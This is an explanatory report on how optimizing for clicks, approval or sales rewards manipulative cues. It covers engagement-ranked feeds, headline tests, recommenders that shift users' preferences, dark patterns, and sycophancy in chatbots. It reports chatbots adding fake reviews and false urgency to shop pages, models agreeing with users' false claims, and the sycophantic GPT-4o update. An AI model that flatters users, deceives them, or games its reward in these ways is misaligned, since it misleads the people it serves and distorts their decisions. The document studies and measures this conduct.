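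The same team also compared two Facebook algorithms. News Feed learns from reactions to posts, which users described as fairly automatic. People You May Know suggests new friends, whom users said they choose more carefully. Among 662 American users, News Feed ranked posts by friends of the user's own race 1.19 positions higher than posts by other friends that users said they wanted to see equally. The friend suggestions of 436 users showed no detectable slant toward their own race. An audit of 200 users in India found a similar pattern between Hindus and Muslims.

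These results fit the theory, but the two algorithms differ in many ways besides how quickly users make the choices they are based on. The researchers also asked different questions about each. For friend suggestions, they asked how familiar the person was, which is only a rough guide to whether the user wanted the suggestion.

### Headlines chosen by readers' clicks

The American news site Upworthy chose its headlines by experiment. Editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story, and the site tested a few of the most promising on randomly chosen visitors to see which drew the most clicks. This was best-of-*N* selection with readers in place of a reward model. According to *Linguistic effects on news headline success* (Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues, 2023), it helped Upworthy and similar publishers arrive at the style now known as clickbait, which was so successful that Facebook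 announced changes to its algorithms in November 2016 to curb it.

*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments, covering 53,699 headlines that the site had displayed 205 million times. Each experiment compared headlines for the same story, which separated the effect of the wording from that of the subject. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word increased the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word reduced it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so one negative word would raise the average click rate from 1.39% to about 1.42%. The effect appeared even though Upworthy presented itself as a source of positive news.

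Robertson and colleagues predicted that words expressing anger, fear and sadness would all increase clicks, but only sadness did. Fear reduced clicks, and anger had no clear effect. They suggest that anger and fear matter more when people decide what to share in public than when they decide what to read in private. Optimizing for clicks may therefore reward different cues than optimizing for shares, even with the same people.

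The effect of curiosity on clicks was similarly hard to predict. In *When curiosity gaps backfire*, Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025) measured how concrete the wording was in 8,977 headline experiments. More concrete headlines gained clicks when the other headlines in the test were vague, and lost clicks when the others were already concrete. Readers seem to click most when a headline reveals enough to interest them but leaves something out. The reward for vagueness shrinks and eventually reverses as vague headlines become common, whereas the worked examples for RLHF assumed a fixed reward gap.

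The headline data contain only clicks, so they don't show whether readers were glad to have read a story. A negative word may also sometimes signal that a story matters. The experiments are strong evidence that feedback can favour a cue, but much weaker evidence that the cue distorted anyone's judgment.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

To find out whether engagement matches people's wishes, researchers need to ask them. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

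The tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose expressed more anger than the most recent tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. The political tweets it chose were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations. In a separate audit, Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023) also found that Twitter amplified emotional and toxic tweets.

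Participants wanted to see the algorithm's choices slightly more than the recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted its political choices less, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site. So for political content, the algorithm was increasing engagement while showing users less of what they said they wanted. Some participants may have been reluctant to admit that they enjoy angry tweets, which would make the gap between what they were shown and what they wanted look larger than it is.

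The team also reordered each person's tweets by whether that person wanted to see more like them. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but about as hostile towards the reader's opponents as before. The improvement came almost entirely from removing opponents' tweets and attacks on the reader's own side. The team had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a real feed built this way might turn out differently. Still, people's considered answers can also be biased, so a company that ranks by approval instead of clicks may introduce a different bias.

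### Changing users to make them easier to please

A recommender can also increase engagement by changing what people like. Suppose a user clicks on three of the ten varied posts in her feed each day. If the system showed her only outrage, she would click on two a day at first, but after ten days she would come to like it and click on five. A system trained to maximize each day's clicks would keep the feed varied. But over 30 days, the varied feed gets 90 clicks and the outrage feed gets 120, so training on the monthly total would favor changing her tastes.

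Carroll and colleagues describe this incentive with a causal diagram in which today's post affects the user's state tomorrow, and that state affects tomorrow's reward. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) used a simulation of media recommendation to test whether a system would act on this incentive. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time, learned to shift the simulated users' preferences.

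*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposed a way to limit how recommenders change users' preferences. The method learns from users' behaviour how their preferences change, predicts the shifts a recommender would cause before deployment, and penalizes those that stray too far from a range defined as safe. In simulations, recommenders trained with the penalty kept preference shifts much closer to that range.

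All of this evidence comes from simulated users. It shows that an algorithm can find and exploit a way of changing people if one exists, but it can't show how far real people's tastes would move, because simulated users change only in the ways the simulation allows.

### Small effects on attitudes

Experiments on real feeds give reasons for caution. Guess and coauthors found that the ranking algorithms of Facebook and Instagram had no significant effect on users' hostility towards the other political side over periods of two weeks to three months, according to Milli and colleagues. Another experiment by Guess's group found that reshared posts increased the amount of political news people saw, without detectably changing their beliefs. Studies of YouTube found that viewers often reached extreme videos through subscriptions or links from other sites, although many people had suspected YouTube's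 recommendations of leading viewers there step by step.

The null results don't contradict the Twitter audit. In the audit, people reported how they felt immediately after each tweet. In the Facebook and Instagram study, they reported their general attitudes weeks later, by which time any irritation may have faded.

If writers learn that hostility earns attention, they may post more of it, and even a chronological feed will become more hostile. The feed experiments would miss this effect because they compare one feed with the other. But the effect is still a hypothesis, and the experiments did measure null results, so the claim that engagement ranking has lasting effects on people's political attitudes is much less secure than the claim that it changes what they see.

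### Optimizing for return visits

Some companies have responded to the problems with clicks by optimizing for longer-term measures. Wang and colleagues looked for behaviour that preceded a lasting increase in how often people used Pinterest. Saving images and exploring related ones in depth were good signs. Clicks and shallow browsing across many topics also looked like good signs, but became bad ones once the team adjusted for how much each person had seen.

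The team then added rewards for deeper sessions and for interest in new topics, and a penalty for images that people opened and quickly closed. The gains were small. Rewarding deeper sessions, for example, increased weekly users by about 0.1%. The penalty initially applied to any image that a user closed within a second. That improved the overall figures for the home feed but reduced engagement and retention among less active users, so the team shortened the limit to half a second for them.

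In the model of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, return visits are a better signal than session length because the forward-looking system 2 decides whether to come back. People would not return to a platform that made them worse off overall, but they would return for a net benefit of 2 even when the platform could have given them 5. The model also assumes that people can predict how a visit will go, which is doubtful when they visit out of habit. Pinterest's tests measured activity, return visits and time spent, but not whether users were glad they had come.

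Optimizing over a longer horizon also brings back the incentive to change users. Platforms considered long-term optimization partly as a cure for clickbait, which Carroll and colleagues find ironic because it could lead to slower manipulation that is harder to detect.

### From choosing posts to writing answers

A recommender selects from items that people have already made, so it can fill a feed with hostile posts only if someone has written them. Optimization can change far more in a chatbot's output, because the chatbot composes its text for one person. Training can adjust the wording of every sentence, and the chatbot can fit a compliment or a warning to something the user mentioned a moment earlier.

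The first three steps of the four-step argument apply well to chatbots. Upworthy's readers favoured certain cues, and Twitter's algorithm amplified angry tweets although its stated task was to predict engagement. This process does not depend on the items being posts or headlines.

The lesson about signals probably applies to chatbots too, though the evidence is mixed. A user can click thumbs-up in a second, whereas an annotator with written guidelines may spend minutes comparing two answers. The film experiments suggest that the quick clicks will be more biased, but the Twitter audit suggests that slower judgments will still be biased, especially where people are judging agreement with their own side.

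The particular cues that worked in feeds may not carry over to chatbots. Posts and headlines compete with dozens of others for attention, and sadness or hostility can help them get it. Someone who has asked a chatbot a question is already waiting for the answer. There is little reason to expect chatbots to write angry answers just because Twitter's feed amplified angry posts. They are more likely to end an answer with a curiosity gap, because the user might otherwise leave at that point.

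We also can't assume that the small effects on attitudes carry over to chatbots. Political loyalties are hard to shift, and each post in a feed appears among many others. People often consult a chatbot when they are about to decide something, such as which phone plan to buy, and a single sentence might sway them. But they can also question the chatbot's answer or ask for the opposite case. We can only find out how large the effect is through experiments that measure chatbot users' decisions.

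A chatbot trained on months of return visits would have the same incentive to change users' preferences as the simulated recommenders, and could act on it through conversation as well as through the choice of what to show. The incentive is weak for a chatbot trained on ratings of single answers, because changing what someone will like next month does little to raise those ratings.

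## Dark patterns found by testing interfaces on users

Companies choose which items to show, and they also optimize the pages around them, including the buttons, pop-ups, default settings and stock notices that people see before they buy. Some of these designs are dark patterns, a term the designer Harry Brignull coined in 2010 for website and app tricks that make people buy or sign up for things they didn't mean to.

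Online shops have tested dark patterns on real customers for years. Their experience is evidence about which biases are profitable to exploit, and about whether choosing designs by a measure of success can favour manipulative ones that nobody intended.

### Kinds of dark pattern and the biases behind them

To find out how common dark patterns are, Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, wrote a program that behaved like a shopper. It visited 53,180 product pages on 11,286 popular English-language shopping sites, put products in the cart and tried to reach the checkout. Software then grouped similar pieces of text, and the researchers searched the groups for dark patterns. They found 1,818 instances on 1,254 sites, about 11% of the total, and matched most of the 15 types to a cognitive bias. These are some of the main types:

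| Dark pattern | Example | Bias | Instances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low-stock message | "Only 3 left in stock" | Scarcity | 632 |
| Countdown timer | A discount that expires when a clock reaches zero | Scarcity | 393 |
| Activity message | "35 people added this item to cart" | Social proof | 313 |
| Shaming opt-out | "No thanks, I like paying full price" | Framing, together with guilt | 169 |
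| Pressured selling | The most expensive bouquet is already selected | Defaults and anchoring, sometimes scarcity | 67 |
| Hard to cancel | Customers join online but can leave only by phone | None | 31 |

Messages about low stock, high demand and expiring offers account for nearly two thirds of the instances, and all rely on scarcity. The true mix is probably different, because the program read only text and missed designs that work through colour or size. Mathur and colleagues took the link between each pattern and its bias from earlier research rather than measuring it in shoppers.

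Many of the messages may have been true. The team checked the 393 countdown timers repeatedly over five days and classed 157 as deceptive, for example because the offer continued after the clock ran out.

### Which patterns change what people do

Strahilevitz (2022), in the slides *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, cautioned that prevalence doesn't prove effectiveness. A tactic used by thousands of shops probably works, but shops also copy each other. Mathur and colleagues identified 22 companies that sold activity messages as a ready-made add-on, some of which advertised the ability to invent orders.

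Luguri and Strahilevitz (2019) tested dark patterns online on large samples that resembled the American adult population. Participants took what looked like a survey about privacy, according to a book chapter on the website Deceptive Patterns. Near the end, they saw an offer of identity-theft protection that used no dark patterns, mild ones or aggressive ones. They believed their own money was at stake, although the researchers never charged anyone.

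The University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* reports that mild dark patterns roughly doubled the number of people who signed up, and aggressive ones made people more than four times as likely to subscribe. When dark patterns were present, the design influenced decisions more than the price did.

Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction stood out as effective. Two of these can work without exploiting a cognitive bias, although Luguri and Strahilevitz describe dark patterns as typically exploiting such biases. Anyone can miss a fee that the page doesn't show, and a rational person may give up on a cancellation form that takes half an hour. Trick questions, such as a box that people must tick to avoid receiving emails, come closer to exploiting a bias because they take advantage of people's tendency to leave defaults alone.

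The evidence that scarcity and social proof increase sales is weaker than their popularity suggests. Shops may favour low-stock messages partly because they are easy to add and rarely make customers angry. *Dark patterns in online shopping* (Sin, Harris and colleagues, 2025) found that every pattern it tested made people more inclined to buy on impulse than the control page did, but the purchases were hypothetical.

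A chatbot can leave out information, though it cannot make a button hard to find. If an assistant recommends plan B without mentioning its connection fee, the customer may give the answer a thumbs-up because nothing in it looks wrong. Optimizing for approval could reward that omission even if the customer judged everything in the answer without bias.

### How a test can select a design that nobody intended

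Narayanan, Mathur and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns*, trace these designs to three older trends: deceptive selling in shops, behavioural research on how to nudge people, and "growth hacking", which means using design and programming tricks to win users quickly. A/B testing made the combination effective. Designers tested several versions on their users to settle details that research on social proof and scarcity doesn't cover, such as whether a hotel site should write "7 people are looking at this hotel right now!" or something else, and how long a countdown should run so that shoppers hurry without panicking.

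In those cases a designer invented the tactic and testing improved it. Narayanan and colleagues also argue that heavy reliance on A/B tests can produce dark patterns that nobody intended. They imagine a search engine that tests a smaller "Sponsored" label on its advertisements. Clicks go up, so the company adopts the smaller label. The designers may only have wanted a tidier page, but clicks rose because fewer people noticed they were clicking on an advertisement.

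Tests on this scale can also detect effects that no designer would notice. Suppose the smaller label raises the share of users who click from 3.00% to 3.06%. A company needs about 1.3 million users per version to detect the difference reliably, a number a large search engine can easily reach. If the company adopts ten changes of this size one after another, clicks rise by 22%, although each change looked trivial.

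The label example is hypothetical, but Narayanan and colleagues mention a real change by Google that made advertisements hard to tell from ordinary results. Google reversed it after a backlash. The researchers presume the change increased clicks, but they don't establish why Google made it.

To separate what designers invented from what testing selected, researchers would need to know which versions a company tested and why its designers proposed them. Companies rarely publish this. In a post preserved in axbom's Twitter archive, Strahilevitz wrote that dark patterns are "presumably" spreading because secret A/B tests have shown them to be the most profitable. That is a reasonable guess about why companies keep dark patterns, but it doesn't explain where the patterns come from. Someone had to write "No thanks, I hate saving money" before a test could select it, and a shop that buys an add-on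 for inventing orders is unlikely to have found the tactic by accident.

People write the versions of a web page that they test, and they usually know which tactics they are testing. With chatbots, reinforcement learning selects among responses the chatbot generates, most of which no designer reads. The route Narayanan and colleagues describe is therefore more plausible for chatbots than for web pages.

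Narayanan and colleagues suggest including at least one long-term measure in each test, such as how many users leave the site. Counting departures would detect a label that makes people abandon the search engine, but not a loss of trust among people who stay. They acknowledge that trust is hard to measure.

### DarkBench: dark patterns in conversation

In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) looked for dark patterns in what chatbots write. They wrote prompts designed to provoke six kinds of behaviour and used language models to generate more, for a total of 660. They gave each prompt once to 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral. Three of those models then judged all 9,240 responses, including their own.

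| Category | What the prompts asked for | What counted as a dark pattern | Average rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sneaking | Rephrasing or summarizing an opinion | Changing its meaning | 79% |
| User retention | Friendship or emotional support | Fostering a sense of friendship | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Dangerous or offensive content | Providing it | 55% |
| Anthropomorphization | Personal experiences or feelings | Answering as if human | 35% |
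| Brand bias | Comparisons of AI models | Favouring the developer's own product | 29% |
| Sycophancy | Agreement with dubious or controversial beliefs | Reinforcing them dishonestly | 13% |

The overall average was 48% when GPT-4o judged the responses, and individual models ranged from 30% to 61%. The average for the same responses was 32% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged them and 43% when Gemini 1.5 Pro did. For user retention, Claude's figure was 49%, compared with 77% for GPT-4o. The ranking of the categories is fairly stable across judges, but the percentages depend heavily on which judge the researchers use.

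These rates also depend on the prompts. In a typical test of user retention, a lonely person asks the chatbot to be a friend, and a warm reply can count as a dark pattern. The 77% rate shows that chatbots often accept such invitations. It isn't evidence that they try to keep people who want to leave, as some companion apps do with emotional farewells. The sycophancy prompts skew the rate downward, since many feature conspiracy theories or pseudoscience, such as the claim that the Earth is flat. A chatbot that corrects those claims may still praise a mediocre business plan, so the 13% rate is probably a poor guide to everyday flattery.

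Several of the benchmark's categories don't involve a cognitive bias. A chatbot that writes an essay in favour of starvation diets does something harmful, but it doesn't exploit a weakness in the requester's judgment. A chatbot that softens an opinion while correcting the grammar misrepresents the user, perhaps because its training favoured balanced language. The benchmark leaves out false scarcity, countdowns, preselected options and shaming, which Kran and colleagues considered rare in conversation or specific to interfaces. It therefore covers hardly any of the tactics most common in shops, and measuring social proof in chatbot replies requires different tests.

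DarkBench also cannot show where the behaviour comes from, because Kran and colleagues tested only finished models, not versions from before reinforcement learning. Models from the same company had similar rates, but they probably share pretraining data and example answers as well as rewards.

DarkBench does not provide enough evidence for its claim that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products. GPT-4 favoured OpenAI in 64% of its brand-bias responses, while Mistral 7B favoured its developer in 1%. A company could produce such a difference on purpose, but a model could also have learned the preference by predicting text, since the internet of the time was full of praise for GPT-4, some of it deserved.

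All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, so their rates should not be applied to the chatbots of late 2026.

### Chatbots that build shop websites

Chatbots can also put dark patterns into the things they make. In *Create a Fear of Missing Out* (2024), Krauß, McGill and colleagues asked 20 people to build a page for a fictional shoe shop with ChatGPT. Half created a product page and half a checkout with a newsletter sign-up. The participants then asked ChatGPT twice to increase sales of the shop's own shoe or newsletter sign-ups. The researchers excluded participants who requested particular design features or used words such as "force".

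Six of the 20 first versions contained a dark pattern. After the two further requests, all 20 did, with an average of five per page. ChatGPT added invented discounts, customer testimonials and limited-time offers, and often explained the psychology behind them. It told one participant that a countdown or a low-stock message would create a fear of missing out. Only one participant received anything like a warning, a remark that a pre-ticked box needed careful handling. Seventeen of the 20 participants were satisfied with the result, and four objected to it on moral grounds when asked.

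Participants asked for more sales and then for more again, though not for deception, so aggressive tactics were a natural response. A page for a fictional shop also needs invented content. A made-up review is a placeholder until someone publishes it, but ChatGPT seldom pointed out that it needed replacing.

*Deception at Scale* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared how often models produce dark patterns with and without a business goal. Four models produced 1,080 parts of shop pages, such as search panels, shopping carts and special-offer banners. Designers found at least one dark pattern in 52.5% of the parts when the instructions mentioned no goal, and in 68.3% when the instructions listed business goals such as higher sales. The share was 46.7% when the instructions asked for a page that was easy to use, but the difference from the no-goal result was not statistically significant.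 All 72 banners contained a dark pattern, compared with 5.6% of search panels.

The definition of dark patterns was broad, and about a fifth of the instances were colours meant to encourage action, such as a red button that would create urgency, according to the model's output. A red button may not exploit a bias, and no shoppers took part in the study. The finding that business goals increase dark patterns is more reliable than the overall percentages because the study used the same standard in each condition.

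### Why imitation is the likelier cause

Both teams suspect that the models learned these designs from existing websites, though neither tested this. Chen and colleagues also instructed the models to make each part closely resemble a real shop. A model trained on thousands of shop pages and plenty of marketing advice can produce a countdown timer without being rewarded for it.

Another reason to doubt learned exploitation here is that the shoppers the countdown is supposed to influence never rate the chatbot's answer. In ordinary chatbot training, feedback comes from the person who requests the page or from a rater who judges it, so the shoppers' bias cannot raise the reward directly. Ratings might still favour dark patterns because site owners want sales or because raters like bright, busy pages, but then the chatbot would be learning to satisfy the site owner or the rater.

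The mix of dark patterns differed between real sites and the generated parts, which seems to be evidence against imitation, but the difference in method could account for much of the gap. Pressure and social influence, including scarcity and social proof, made up 91% of the dark patterns that Mathur and colleagues found on real sites and 14% of those in the generated parts. Designs that steer people through layout, colour or missing information made up 5.6% on real sites and 63.2% in the generated parts. The program that visited real sites could not detect colour, and isolated parts of a page offer little room for testimonials. When ChatGPT built whole pages for Krauß and colleagues, it used plenty of discounts, reviews and urgency.

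DeepSeek-V3 included dark patterns in 46.3% of its parts and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 60.7%, so something in how developers build models affects the rate. Neither team compared the same model before and after reinforcement learning, which would help show whether the reward is responsible.

That could change if a shop let a language model continually rewrite its pages and trained the model on sales. The feedback would then come from the shoppers the countdown is meant to hurry. Krauß and colleagues warn that such a system could also adapt its tactics to each visitor. The model would first produce a countdown by imitation, then learn from sales how often to use it and on whom.

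## Agreement and flattery

Agreement and praise act on the person who clicks thumbs-up, unlike a countdown timer on a shop page, so learned exploitation should be easier to find here than in web design. Researchers have examined all four steps of the argument in the case of sycophancy. They have mostly tested whether chatbots side with users who are wrong, and have studied praise alone less often.

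### Do raters prefer agreement?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five chatbots, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The chatbots were more positive about an argument when users said they liked it, and they sometimes gave up correct answers when users questioned them. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Developers had trained all five chatbots with human feedback, so the team investigated that training as a possible cause.

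They took 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful response for Anthropic. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A regression then estimated how much each feature mattered when the others were equal:

P(*A* preferred to *B*) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here φᵢ is 1 if response *A* has more of feature *i*, −1 if *B* does, and 0 if they are equal. The weight αᵢ measures how strongly raters favour the feature, and σ is the function that converts reward gaps into probabilities. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs held back for testing, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

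No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Raters also favoured truthful responses.

Under the reweighting formula with β = 4, even a six-point preference raises the share of responses showing a habit from 20% to 40%.

However, a response can match a user's beliefs simply because the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, therefore used a language model to judge whether users' claims were valid. The model then rated each response on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It flagged agreement as inappropriate if the response failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. Its judgments matched those of most human labellers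 on 92% of 299 test examples.

The team applied this method to three preference datasets. The gap is the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

| Preference data | Who chose | Preferred response more agreeable | Preferred response less agreeable | Gap, in points | Gap for inappropriate agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
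| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of the user | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +2.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website that compares models | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +2.0 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +0.1 |

The gap was often largest where agreement was warranted. For valid factual claims, it was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because annotators generally prefer agreement.

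### How both findings can hold

The two studies' findings are closer than they look. Both analysed HH-RLHF, where the two responses were equally agreeable in 39.6% of pairs. In the remaining pairs, the more agreeable response won 59% of the time, close to the 56% that a six-point effect would produce.

The small gaps for inappropriate agreement are also partly due to ties. In 85% of HH-RLHF pairs, either both responses agreed inappropriately or neither did. In the remaining pairs, people preferred the response that agreed inappropriately 58% of the time, compared with 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. A reward model learns about a cue only from such mixed pairs, so a gap of two points can still lead it to favour inappropriate agreement.

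These percentages don't show why the agreeing response won. It may have been longer or more useful in other ways. The earlier regression adjusted for such features but did not account for whether the user was right, while the Meta study checked whether the user was right but did not adjust for those features. Together they support a modest preference for agreement in two of the three datasets, including some cases where the user was wrong.

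The gap seems to depend on who does the rating. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The large gap in Chatbot Arena, where voters rate answers to their own prompts, fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that such raters reward agreement more. But the datasets also differ in their topics and in how the responses were generated. Chatbot Arena usually compares two different models, and the more agreeable one may be better in other respects.

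A preference for agreement need not come from a cognitive bias either. Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers pairs of responses to 266 common misconceptions. In each pair, one response agreed persuasively with the mistaken user, while the other corrected the user and explained why. The crowdworkers usually chose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They were judging replies to someone else's misconceptions, so pleasure at having their own views confirmed probably doesn't explain the times they chose agreement. They couldn't look anything up, so they probably couldn't tell which answer was right.

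### How agreement enters the reward

Sharma and colleagues used the same misconceptions to test whether the reward model for Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained partly on HH-RLHF, inherited the preference. It scored a persuasive response that agreed with the user higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing response, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. The test was demanding because the researchers had selected each agreeing response as the best of 4,096 attempts.

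AI judges that score answers against a written rubric can also reward agreement during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether rubrics about kindness and support lead judges to do this.

The researchers started with thousands of values that chatbots had expressed in real conversations and picked 20 because they were likely to favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Claude Opus then wrote the rubrics from a prompt that did not mention sycophancy. The rubric for supportiveness nevertheless rewarded validating the user's views, and the one for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also had a "suppressed" rubric, which prioritized its opposite.

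The team trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, on each of the 40 rubrics, using the judge's scores as the reward. After 1,000 steps, models trained to emphasize a value agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of test conversations, compared with 36.93% for models trained on the suppressed rubrics. This difference of 2.95 percentage points had grown steadily from 0.34 points at step 10. It was positive for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points.

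A model trained with a neutral judge scored 37.89%, so emphasizing these values added only two points to an already high rate. Randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. The experiment therefore shows that optimization can amplify a slant in a rubric, but it doesn't show how often real rubrics are slanted.

It also falls short of learned exploitation, because no human rater took part and so no human bias could earn the reward. Some of the rubrics came close to naming agreement as a criterion, so a developer could have found the problem by reading them. The less visible risk is that a developer asks only for a pleasant manner and gets agreement as well. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported in *Nature* in 2026 that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

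### Mixed results from optimization

Once the reward favours agreement, stronger optimization should produce more of it. Sharma and colleagues tested this with the Claude 2 reward model and got mixed results.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" first tested best-of-*N* sampling, in which a reward model selected the highest-scoring of up to 32 responses from an earlier model. As the number of responses increased, the selected ones agreed less often with users' mistaken answers and repeated users' mistakes less often, such as attributing a poem to the wrong poet. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, repeated mistakes became more common, as did feedback slanted towards what the user liked. The same reward model thus had opposite effects on how often mistakes were repeated, depending on the starting model, the prompts and the method.

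The reward model did favor some sycophantic responses, though. When the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the text it scored, it selected less sycophantic responses. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and example answers must have contributed too.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a commercial product is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's engineers created many candidate versions, each trained slightly differently. They chose the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, then compared them in an A/B test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that employees called the winner HH. Four employees told them that it led in approval and daily return visits, but neither their report nor OpenAI's accounts give the size of that lead.

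The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and thought it felt off because it was too eager to prolong the conversation and to validate users in over-the-top language. But HH did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and none of the evaluations the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI admits that it had to choose between positive test results and a few experts' subjective doubts, and that it chose wrongly.

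The release reached all users on Friday, 25 April. Many immediately complained that ChatGPT flattered them. One user jokingly proposed a café that served soggy cereal, and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI found that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company changed the chatbot's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

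OpenAI is more certain about some causes than others. It states as fact that the update added the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Its early assessment is that the changes together weakened the main reward signal. It says users' feedback, which sometimes favours agreeable responses, "likely" amplified the shift.

The company adds that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement published earlier that week, OpenAI said more bluntly that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries go further, reporting that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to conversations that users had liked.

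HH won the A/B test on both approval and return visits, which is strong evidence that selecting versions by users' reactions can favour a sycophantic one. The case is weaker evidence that the thumbs-up reward made HH sycophantic, because none of these accounts describes the direct test of retraining the model without that reward and comparing the results.

The complaints and the test results can both be accurate, because an A/B test measures average reactions and the people who complained were OpenAI's most vocal users. Praise may also please people at first and annoy them after a few days. OpenAI hinted at this in its first statement, when it admitted that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

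Withdrawing HH did not fully solve the problem. OpenAI replaced it with GG, a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates, which included GG, had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Flattery may therefore have built up over more than one release.

### Sycophancy rates in later models

OpenAI added tests for sycophancy after the rollback and in August 2025 released GPT-5, which was less validating and which some users found cold. But the company still had an incentive to please users. By October, the head of ChatGPT was telling employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a company memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

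Newer models are nevertheless less sycophantic in at least one large comparison. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages that tempt a chatbot to endorse a doubtful claim, and varied how open the user seemed to disagreement. These are the rates of inappropriate agreement for four pairs of older and newer models:

| Model | User closed to disagreement | User open to disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
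| GPT-4o | 45.3% | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.3% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.9% | 36.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.1% | 18.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34.6% | 13.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 1.5% | 4.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The newest models in the study were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Claude 4.6 models. All have since had successors, so these figures do not describe the leading models of late 2026. The figures also depend on the test, in which a Claude model wrote the messages and Gemini models graded the responses. None of the claims was valid, so a chatbot that challenged everything would get a perfect score.

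Most of the models agreed more often with users who seemed unwilling to hear criticism. This could be a sign of learned exploitation, but the models could also have copied it from human writing, since people avoid arguing with someone who is defensive.

Rates may be quite different in real conversations. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, a 2026 Anthropic study quoted by Simon Willison, found sycophantic behaviour in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Those rates are far above the Claude results in the table, but the table's results come from single messages written for a test.

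A model's sycophancy ranking can reverse from one benchmark to another. Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic among the models covered by SycEval, which tests whether models give in when users dispute their answers, but as the least sycophantic in ELEPHANT, which measures excessive validation of a person's self-image.

The overall trend is uncertain for the same reason. Gubailovsky's Russian-language report *AI Models No Longer Invent References but Flatter More and More* describes a Stanford study that tracked known weaknesses of language models over time. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but the tendency to agree with users had grown.

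### What agreement does to people's judgment

The last step of the argument requires evidence about users. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines how agreement affects people in a conflict with someone else.

The researchers first compared 11 models with human advisers. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed users' actions 48% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged against the writer in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. This figure is less striking because the models could answer only "in the wrong" or "not in the wrong", so random answers would have produced about 50%.

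Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then measured the effects on people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four Reddit conflicts. They read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong, then wrote a message to the other person. One experiment also varied whether the reply had a warm or a neutral tone. In the other, some participants were told that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI.

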